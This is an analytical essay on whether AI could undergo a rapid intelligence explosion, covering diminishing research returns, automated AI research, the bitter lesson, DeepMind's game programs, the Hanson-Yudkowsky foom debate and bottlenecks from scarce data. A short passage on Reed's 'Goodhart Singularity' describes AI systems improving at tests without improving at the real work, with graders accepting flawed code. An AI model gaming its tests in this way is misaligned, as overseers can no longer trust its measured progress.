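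Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Bostrom had used the same trend to suggest that improvement gets easier, but he assumed that research effort was roughly constant, and Thorstad is right that it wasn't.

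But the chip figures are less discouraging for a takeoff than they seem. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in 43 years, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. So each doubling of transistors required roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If AI systems did the research, and each doubling in chip capacity raised their research effort by 14%, growth would continue at the same pace. If it raised their effort by more, growth would accelerate. A feedback loop can continue despite diminishing returns if the supply of research grows fast enough to offset them, which couldn't happen when the researchers were all people.

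Thorstad objects that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. A chip in 2022 could have about 33 million times as many transistors as one in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research in which exponential increases in computing power produced at best linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. If doubling an AI's hardware made it only 2% more productive as a researcher, the self-improvement loop would slow down.

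The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks because players' ratings are based on the logarithm of their odds of winning. Each extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The argument depends on how much more a machine contributes to AI research, which neither ratings nor odds measure.

Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks can limit growth, using an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. He adds that physical limits eventually stop every kind of growth. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. These limits rule out infinite intelligence, but they don't show that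 growth would stop near the human level. A tenfold or hundredfold increase within a year could still be too fast for governments to respond to.

Chalmers suggested that small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Even among people, then, general intelligence differs from the ability to design machines, which is what a takeoff depends on.

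Another reason Bostrom expected easy progress around human level is that a new human-level AI could quickly read everything people have written and become much more capable. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why an AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet by then. Large language models support this doubt, since they learn from an enormous amount of text long before they can do a researcher's job. A sudden gain from adding hardware is similarly doubtful, because companies usually buy powerful equipment for their most promising system while they are still developing it.

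### Automating AI research

Many people now make a narrower argument than Good did. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, whether or not they could do anything else. That work includes reading papers, proposing changes to a training method, writing the code, running experiments and judging the results. In this argument, these several abilities are parts of one loop. How much the resulting AI would help fields with little data is a separate question.

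The feedback loop can be very weak when AI does only a small part of the work. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. A tool that did most of an AI researcher's job would speed up the next improvement much more.

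Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, but in 2026 the company also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. These findings are compatible. If AI did a third of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only one and a half times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, measured in hours rather than number of tasks. Both findings come from a company assessing its own research, so they are fairly weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

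Even complete automation might not produce the curve that shoots up to infinity. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth is harder to get than recent economic models imply. He focuses on the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if this time rapidly shrinks towards zero.

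For example, suppose each new model takes six months to develop and train, and is twice as good at AI research as the last. After five years, the tenth new model is about a thousand times as good as the original. This growth is very fast, but only exponential. If the gains increased, from twofold to fourfold to eightfold, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite, because only ten generations fit into five years. Ord thinks people have neglected this intermediate class of growth rates.

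Generation time also affects whether institutions could respond. If every improvement required a new training run of several months, a government would have at least that long between generations. If AI systems could improve themselves through small software changes, without retraining, a generation might take a day. The number of abilities involved wouldn't matter much in either case.

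## Has AI advanced through narrow systems or general methods?

Most of AI's famous successes before about 2020 were narrow systems, but general methods produced many of them. Critics of forecasts of rapid progress emphasise the narrow systems, because if every success took its own engineering, AI would reach laboratories, factories and boardrooms one at a time. Defenders of these forecasts argue from the general methods that a method that has worked in ten fields may need only data and computing power to work in an eleventh.

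### The record of narrow systems

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which was less general than its name suggests. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. This procedure could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and prove theorems in logic. But for each new problem, someone had to write out the possible situations, the permitted actions and a table of which actions reduced which differences. Nobody could write such a table for running a shop, and even well-defined problems soon had too many combinations to search.

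Many researchers concluded that machines lacked knowledge. In the 1970s and 1980s they built expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. When its developers removed the medical rules, they had an empty "shell" that others could fill with rules about lung disease. But someone had to collect a new set of rules from specialists for each new use.

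Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined a general search method with knowledge specific to chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how such programs work. Grandmasters help choose features of a position, such as king safety or a pair of bishops. The program gives each feature a weight, adds up the total, and searches through millions of positions for the best one it can reach. The search uses alpha-beta, which skips moves that can't affect the result. Alpha-beta works in many two-player games, but the chess features are useless elsewhere.

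Until the 2010s, engineers also had separate systems for speech, vision and translation. Speech recognisers contained models of the sounds in words, vision programs looked for edges, and translation programs used tables of matching phrases. Some ideas spread between fields, though. For example, in the late 1980s IBM researchers applied a statistical method from speech recognition to translation, treating a French sentence as a garbled version of an English one. Deep learning later became the main method in all three fields, though at first each still had its own network.

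AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. Its designers built parts of the network around the geometry of proteins and the comparison of related ones. They also used attention, the mechanism that language models use to determine which parts of an input are relevant to each other, but AlphaFold couldn't do language tasks such as translation. It learned from a large public archive of protein structures, and few other sciences have a comparable archive.

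### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he argues that general methods that exploit computation work best in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers like to build their knowledge of a field into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a method based on search or learning does better once computers are fast enough.

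Speech recognition is one of his examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the American defence agency DARPA, some teams built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and much more computation beat them. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* quotes a joke attributed to Frederick Jelinek, who worked on speech at IBM: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up."

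Sutton also counts Deep Blue as a victory for general methods, writing that it won through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who wanted a program to understand chess as people do. He is only half right, because the search relied on handmade features. Deep Blue can therefore be cited by either side, as evidence for general methods because of its search or for narrow systems because of its chess knowledge.

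His argument is also mostly about computation, and more computation doesn't always produce more data. A chess program can create its own practice games, but a speech recogniser needs recordings of people talking. So the lesson is most convincing in domains where a computer can generate its own training data.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs are probably the clearest evidence for Sutton's view, because each new program worked without some of the knowledge that people had given the previous one.

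| Program | Human games | Handmade features | Given the rules | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | A few | Yes | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | No | No | No | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games |

AlphaGo learned from the moves of human experts and then from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. DeepMind (2017) lists two other simplifications. AlphaGo Zero's only input was the black and white stones on the board, and a single network replaced AlphaGo's separate networks for choosing moves and predicting winners.

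AlphaZero extended this to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. For each position, its network produces a probability p for every move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search then explores many continuations, guided by p and v, and arrives at better move probabilities, π. When the game ends with the result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

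where Σ adds up over the moves. (A further term discourages large weights.) The squared part shrinks when the network predicts results well, and the rest shrinks when its immediate guesses match what the search found. The network therefore learns to see at once what previously took a search, and the next search starts from better guesses. Nothing in this formula is about chess.

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what a position means, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forwards, so AlphaZero didn't use it. Silver and colleagues used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, though they still encoded the board and moves according to each game's rules. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second,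 compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but it had trained on games generated by 5,000 specialised processors. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program of this kind could be both general and strong.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which, unlike AlphaZero, isn't given the rules. MuZero turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It predicts the next hidden state and any reward for each action it considers, and uses these predictions to search through possible futures. The hidden state only has to help predict rewards, good moves and the eventual result, so it doesn't need to resemble the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and beat the previous best method on 42 of the 57 Atari games.

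These programs were still narrow. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so the copy that played chess couldn't play shogi. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. MuZero also needed a lot of practice, seeing 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames per second. A version designed to learn from less still needed about 39 days of play. Computers can run ten years of Pac-Man in 12 hours, but they can't speed up a real factory that way.

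### One model for many language tasks

In language, the systems themselves became general. Until the late 2010s, a company that wanted to translate documents, sort customer reviews and answer questions usually trained a separate system for each task, each on its own set of labelled examples. From 2018, it could start with one pretrained model, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune a copy for each task. With GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, a user could often just describe the task in the prompt and give a few examples.

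GPT-3 was more convenient than specialized systems but not usually better. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 71.8 out of 100 with 32 examples of each task. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Later general models closed this gap and replaced the separate systems for most everyday language tasks.

GPT-3 partly fits the bitter lesson, because its engineers didn't write rules of grammar or translation into it. But it was useful because it had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without human games. The bitter lesson is a warning about writing knowledge in by hand, and a model may still need a great deal of knowledge that people have already recorded.

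### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these issues before any of these programs existed, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards. "Foom" is their word for a takeoff in which one AI improves itself very quickly and far surpasses everything else. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

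Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements and a great deal of "content", meaning accumulated knowledge and skills. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computer tools could help people build better computer tools, and his team tried to do that. It lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He also thought that most AI successes came when hardware got cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously, and that most of the big recent successes came from a better ability to combine many small contributions.

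Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into the design of minds to matter most. Human brains are only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, yet people build things that chimpanzees can't. He attributed this difference mainly to better mental algorithms. He thought that typing facts into a computer without such algorithms would produce only "a tape recorder playing back human words".

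In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that players had developed over centuries, and it played better without it. A simple design from a single laboratory reached superhuman level after three days of self-play. He granted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he thought the result showed that very fast gains were possible even without self-improvement.

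Hanson replied that it was one more simple, general tool. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and nobody expected those tools to take over the economy. Most real software combines many tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to do the same, so he learned little from the discovery of another tool.

Hanson had the stronger argument about how broad the achievement was, because a computer can always tell who has won a game of Go. But AlphaZero appeared less than two months later, and the same method worked in two other games with very different rules. The method was more reusable than his comparison with sorting suggests, though still only for board games.

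Language models provide a better test. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compares the two men's predictions with what had happened by 2023 and finds Hanson's slightly more accurate.

| Issue | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts | Promising | Hopeless | Language models didn't need it |
| Sharing improvements between AI projects | Fairly easy | Difficult | Developers do it all the time |
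| Computing power | Very important | Less important than algorithms | Models used vastly more of it |
| Knowledge accumulated by people | Essential | Much less important than design | Models train on as much of it as developers can get |

Yudkowsky's prediction about computing power was far off. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. But computing power alone didn't produce language models. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* uses the example of decision trees, an older technique that can identify objects in a standard set of small images with 45% accuracy. It claims there is no way to get them to 99%. More computing power helps a lot only with a suitable algorithm, and finding one takes insight.

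Yudkowsky later claimed that GPT-3 had vindicated him because one simple design had learned many tasks, while Hanson had expected separate training for many domains. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction of this in the original debate. Yudkowsky did say that an AI with roughly human skill at biology research would probably also be able to learn many other jobs, but such breadth doesn't imply a simple design.

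The argument over big and small insights has a similar problem, because someone can describe GPT-4 either as GPT-3 with hundreds of small improvements or as the same basic idea on a larger scale. The basic design turned out simpler than Hanson's picture of complicated software suggested, but GPT-4 was built mostly with the content and computing power that he had emphasised.

### Three questions about the history

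The claim that AI progress has been narrow could mean that individual systems aren't general, that the methods behind them aren't general, or that developers still have to train or program for each field separately.

| | General system? | General method? | Separate work for each field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | No | The shell, but not the rules | Yes |
| Deep Blue | No | The search, but not the chess features | Yes |
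| AlphaZero | No | Yes, for games like chess and Go | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | Partly | Yes |
| GPT-3 | Yes, for text | Yes | Mostly no |
| Leading models of 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in pretraining, but often afterwards |

The claim that AI has advanced through narrow systems is mostly true of systems before 2020 and much less true of methods. The last column matters most for domains with little data, because even a very general method may need new examples for every task.

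Even pretraining involves decisions about particular fields. Developers have to choose how much of the text should be computer code, for instance, because the mixture affects what the model does well. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that Google's PaLM 2 paper credited more people with work on the data (18) than on the architecture.

The later stages of training are more specialised. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for its AI to learn from. Developers also build practice environments, such as a copy of an online shop where a model can try thousands of times to order the right pair of socks while a program checks the basket. A team that wants a model to learn accounting has to build a different environment.

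This is a little like the expert systems of the 1980s, because specialists are again supplying what they know about one field at a time. But MYCIN's rules were no use outside medicine, whereas a model trained on an imitation shopping website may also get better at using other websites.

### Have general models overtaken specialists?

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised systems within a year. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method from AlphaZero. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, a version of Google's general Gemini model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the 4.5 hours that contestants get,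 enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for a general model of its own.

Google had still prepared Gemini with a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some tips on tackling Olympiad questions. So the general system that beat the specialist did not rely on general training alone.

OpenAI made a cleaner comparison in programming. It entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with a specially trained model and a procedure, designed by its engineers, for generating thousands of candidate programs and choosing between them. This system finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the special procedure, and it scored above the gold medal threshold. o3 had learned by itself to write simple, slow programs to check its faster ones. This is an example of the bitter lesson, although o3 had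 also had a lot of practice at programming. OpenAI has since released versions of its general models tuned for coding, so specialised training evidently still helps.

Forecasting has advanced through both specialised and general models. Specialised models remain the natural choice for weather. DeepMind's GraphCast, which was trained on almost four decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional system on most measures in 2023. A language model can run such a program, but text about storms is a poor substitute for training on weather records. For elections, wars and prices, developers usually start from a general model and add a news search and a way of combining several forecasts. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley built a system of this kind, which also fine-tuned a model on its own most successful forecasts. It came close to, but did not match, the combined judgement of human forecasters.

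General models seem to overtake specialized ones most easily when a task is mostly language or code and a computer can check the answers. Specialized models keep their lead longer when the important data are measurements, such as air pressures or the positions of atoms. Three fields are too few to establish a rule, but AlphaFold also fits the pattern.

### Can the record predict the future?

Any forecast from history needs a reference class, the set of past cases that the future should resemble. Suppose someone lists twelve landmark AI systems up to 2019, all narrow, and two since then, both general. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next one will be narrow as

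(narrow systems so far + 1) / (all systems so far + 2)

The chance is 13/16 (81%) if we count all fourteen systems and 1/4 (25%) if we count only the two recent ones, and the formula gives us no way to tell which list is right.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to predict the effects of advanced AI. Hanson compared its arrival with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three events that had greatly increased the world's growth rate. He preferred ideas that economists had already tested on real cases. Yudkowsky complained that such arguments turn into "reference class tennis", in which everyone has a favourite analogy and nobody examines how the new thing would work. Hanson's approach did well on computing power and on the sharing of improvements, which is a reason to take old patterns seriously. But it did poorly on Cyc, and these predictions are a small sample.

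People have also been bad at guessing which abilities go together. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* notes that early researchers expected vision and movement to be easier for machines than planning and reasoning, and that many people thought a champion chess program would need abstract ideas such as "controlling the centre". It also warns that a method can solve an easy version of a problem but never the full one. Alpha-beta search with chess knowledge beat every human at chess, but the same approach failed at Go. This is a good reason not to assume either that language models will master everything or that they will stop where earlier methods stopped.

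The change around 2020 weakens the narrow-history argument further. Someone extrapolating from the systems of 2019 would have wrongly expected translation, summarising and coding to need separate programs in 2026, though they would have been right to expect separate programs for weather and proteins, and to expect developers to still pay for training in particular fields.

One of Hanson's forecasts assumes that each AI speciality keeps advancing at its own past speed. He asked AI researchers how far their specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, which implies that reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total at a steady pace. The assumption failed for language, where one method accelerated many specialities at once, but it could still hold for work in which every new skill requires its own slow collection of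 data.

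## Does transformative AI depend on domains where data are scarce?

If AI needs separate, slowly collected data for every new skill, it will reach some jobs much later than others. Whether this delays transformative AI depends on how much the rest of the economy relies on those jobs. It probably relies on many of them, though people can redesign some work to avoid the skills for which data are scarce.

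### Four kinds of scarcity

Data can be scarce for at least four reasons.

- **Few examples exist.** A doctor who specialises in a disease with 200 known patients has 200 cases to learn from, and so does a machine.
- **Feedback is slow or costly.** A forester who chooses which trees to plant may wait forty years to see the timber.
- **The skill is tacit and nobody has recorded it.** A chef judges a sauce by its smell and thickness, and the recipe leaves most of this out.
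- **The situation occurs only once.** A diplomat who is trying to end a war can study earlier wars but can't replay this one.

Many jobs combine several of these. A chief executive makes one-off decisions, may not be able to explain how she made them, and waits years for the results.

Some data also exist but are private. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* says nobody could yet hand an AI a task like troubleshooting an underperforming team. A reader replied that an AI with access to the team's emails and chat messages might do it better than an average manager. Lack of access is indeed different from lack of ability, and a company can grant access in an afternoon. But old emails don't show what would have happened if the manager had acted differently.

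Second Thoughts also points out that the tasks easiest to test are the easiest to train on. A bar exam is much easier to mark than a year of practising law, so test scores tend to make AI look closer to replacing lawyers than it is.

### The hardest tasks set the limit

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang note that the trend growth of output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. They argue that AI will break this limit only if it improves every essential sector, because the sectors it doesn't improve will be bottlenecks that hold back the others.

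Their example is an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times as fast but does nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because people soon have all the essays they want but still need buildings.

The arithmetic is simple if nothing can replace the slow work. Suppose AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Output rises by a factor of

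1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI speeds up 20% of a job a thousandfold, the worker produces only about 25% more, since 1 / (0.8 + 0.0002) is about 1.25.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Output if that part is 10 times as fast | Output if it is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

When AI does a fifth of the work, total output is about the same whether AI is ten or a thousand times as fast as a person. But if AI is a thousand times as fast, going from 99% of the work to all of it multiplies output by eleven. So automating a few tasks where data are scarce could raise output more than a great deal of further progress in mathematics and code.

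The essay economy fits the formula if writing takes half of everyone's time, since making writing a hundred times faster then gives an overall speed-up of 1.98 times. This assumes that the writers can retrain as builders. If they can't, the economy produces no more buildings than before.

Ramani and Wang think something similar has already happened. Manufacturing and farming became far more productive, so televisions and food became relatively cheap. Healthcare and education still needed about as much labour and took a growing share of people's income. The economist Charles Jones makes the same point about computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computer owners' productivity has grown far less than the number of transistors.

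Scarce data explain only some of the bottlenecks. Ramani and Wang also mention London Underground drivers, who still have their jobs decades after engineers developed the technology to replace some or all of their work, and more training data wouldn't change that.

Some of their other evidence now looks weak. In 2023 they doubted that another tenfold increase in the computing power behind AI models was practical. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The bottleneck argument doesn't depend on that forecast, though, because more computing power doesn't by itself speed up construction.

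### Can people work around the slow tasks?

One reply is that people can reorganise the work. A robot that scrubbed plates at a sink would need a delicate sense of touch, but a dishwasher doesn't, because it sprays hot water at plates in a rack. In the example above, if reorganisation also halved the time needed for the other 80% of the job, output would rise by 150% instead of 25%.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat many inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Automating tilling by copying a man with a spade would have been much harder.

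Other jobs are harder to redesign. It isn't obvious how to reorganise the care of eight-year-olds so that nobody has to understand them. Bayesian Investor argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that such jobs may not matter much for growth. Dementia care might be hard to automate, but an industrial company doesn't need it to expand. Bayesian Investor expects the bottlenecks after 2030 to be mostly things like energy, not human labour.

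This is plausible for the output of factories and power stations, but less so for the economy as a whole. Families would still want people to care for their relatives, and would spend more of their income on that care as manufactured goods became cheaper. An economy could therefore produce ten times as many goods while its total measured output grew much less.

A second reply is that software and research alone might transform growth. Software alone probably can't, because if it made up 5% of the economy and became free, by the formula above, output would rise by only about 5%. Research is different because a discovery can raise productivity in many other industries, including ones that employ no researchers.

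But slow experiments can hold research back too. In Ramani and Wang's example, AI summarises the papers but people still have to move fluids between test tubes. This objection is weaker for AI research than for biology, because most AI experiments are programs.

Jones and Tonetti include automated research in their growth model but still find slow acceleration. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060 and only once machines have taken over the last essential tasks. These simulations are preliminary, and the historical figures behind them rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated which tasks. Other economists find faster acceleration. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth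 can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as machines take over tasks quickly enough. The results of both models therefore depend heavily on how quickly AI can learn new tasks.

### Practising a job or generalising to it

That speed depends on how AI systems learn. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two approaches in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it will do. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can understand a new task with little or no training on it.

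Ngo gives running a company as an example of a job that the task-based approach can't easily handle. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games of Go in a few days. But if a chief executive's decisions take five years to play out, a million attempts would take five million years of company history, and each failure could bankrupt a real firm. An AI chief executive would have to learn most of the job from something other than running companies.

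People can learn to run a company without millions of attempts. Boards often appoint someone who has never been a chief executive, and some of them do well because they have spent twenty years managing smaller teams, reading accounts and watching other people run companies. An AI may not be able to learn the job the same way, since those twenty years may teach things that a model can't get from text.

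This is why transfer is the deciding question. Without transfer, every data-poor task is a separate obstacle, and someone has to remove nearly all of them before the numbers in the last rows of the table apply. Progress on data-rich tasks could remove many of these obstacles at once if transfer is strong. Many intermediate cases are also possible, such as a model that needs a tenth as many examples of each new job as it would have without its earlier training.

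In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), David Hugh-Jones is sceptical that skills learned in one setting transfer to another. He asks whether a good lawyer's tacit skills would help an AI to be a good doctor, or whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would carry over to Bristol. Since people spend years specialising, he expects AI to master one field at a time. But the planner is a poor example, because an experienced planner who moved from Leeds to Bristol would surely need far less training than a beginner.

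*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) shows how much even weak transfer between tasks could matter. In their model, work on a task produces data, which make machines better at that task. If data from one task never help with others, machines may never take over every task. When customers can easily switch to products that machines make well, investment goes to the tasks that already have the most data, and those tasks then produce still more.

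The result changes if data from each task help with a few similar ones. Data from driving a van might help with driving a forklift, and data from driving a forklift might help with stacking goods in a warehouse. If chains like this connect every pair of tasks, machines eventually do nearly all the work, even if data from van driving don't directly help with most of it.

"Eventually" could be a long time. If data-rich industries mainly help each other and have weak links to the rest, machines take over those industries quickly while people still do most of the other work. Machines also take over the last tasks slowly if the stock of machines is fixed. For example, if the share of tasks that people do fell in proportion to 1/time, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it had taken to reach 10%. When Farboodi and colleagues let the stock of machines grow, the model produces explosive growth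 instead. The model shows what transfer between tasks would lead to, but it doesn't estimate how much transfer there is, because they assume the links between tasks instead of measuring them.

### Ways round scarcity

Developers have five main ways to deal with a shortage of data.

1. They can collect more, by paying experts, recording people at work or releasing a product and watching how people use it. This works best for skills that nobody has recorded.
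2. They can simulate the task, which shortens slow feedback if the simulation is accurate enough. A forester's simulation is no use if it is wrong about next century's pests.
3. They can rely on transfer from domains with plenty of data. For a situation that occurs only once, some kind of transfer is unavoidable.
4. They can build more sample-efficient learners.
5. They can have automated AI researchers do any of the first four.

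The fifth matters most for forecasts of a fast takeoff. If AI systems become excellent at AI research, which is rich in data, they might solve the problem of scarce data in every other domain.

### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this won't happen quickly. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doesn't think a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the economy, would learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company.

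He first argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs they have only descriptions of the work. Code is an exception because the text of a program is the program itself, while a book about negotiation only describes negotiating. He compares current training to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of from games, and says that Claude can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

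He then considers the obvious remedies. Better sample efficiency doesn't help if there are no relevant data, and simulation doesn't help if the simulator lacks the crucial information. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for until someone offers it to them, so an isolated AI can't work it out by thinking harder.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI would have to judge its progress by tests, and would get better at the tests without necessarily getting better at the work. Reed's evidence is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding benchmark. If tests are this unreliable for software, they are probably even less reliable for politics or sales.

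A natural reply is that AI research produces learning algorithms, so automated researchers wouldn't have to know how to run a company. They would only have to invent a system that could learn quickly on the job. Reed answers that they couldn't tell which learning algorithm was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

This answer seems too strong. Researchers can create scarcity in a domain with plenty of data by hiding most of the data. They could give each algorithm 50 rounds of an unfamiliar computer game, or 50 pages of an unfamiliar language, and see which one learns most. They would need thousands of varied tasks, which they already have. General methods also have a much better record of working in new fields than individual systems do.

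Reed's worry does apply to what such tests leave out. Games and languages give quick, clear feedback. An algorithm that researchers selected for learning from quick feedback might work very badly when the feedback is late and ambiguous, as it is for a chief executive. Even a faster learner also needs some experience, which it can get only by doing the job.

So the disagreement is partly about how much experience a new system would need after deployment. Copies can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a sales agent each have a hundred conversations a day, together they can learn from a million conversations daily. This helps when each worker sees few cases but the world contains many. It doesn't help the forester, because the trees would still take forty years to grow, however many copies there were.

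Reed expects superintelligence to come through a long period of releasing products and collecting data, though he doesn't claim that the world will look normal in fifty years. One reader replied that companies will start with industries where products are easy to release and data are easy to collect, and that each industry will add to the models' ability to generalise. If that is right, dependence on the real world would make a takeoff slower, but it could still be fast.

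### Deployment as a source of data

Developers already use their products to collect training data. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, mention the coding company Cursor, which can turn its users' work into practice tasks. AI developers also partner with companies such as Shopify, Stripe and the biology software firm Benchling, and Barber and Denain think these companies often help create practice tasks around their own software. Some firms refuse to cooperate. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

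There is also a market for records of people using software. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on AI data companies, gives a price of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a piece of work. A contact at the AI developer DeepSeek advised the founder of one profitable app to stop making products and sell his data.

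These prices show that developers value data from real work, but not how much the data improve a model. 硅星人 reports that developers have begun to test whether each purchase helps and have blacklisted suppliers whose data were bad.

### The price of expert practice

Where deployment doesn't provide enough data, developers pay experts to produce it. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes the work of Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, for the data company Mercor. She asks a model questions that a patient or a doctor might ask, then grades the answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that she and other specialists have agreed on. Experts can earn hundreds of dollars an hour. An analyst at PitchBook valued the industry at $17 billion or more.

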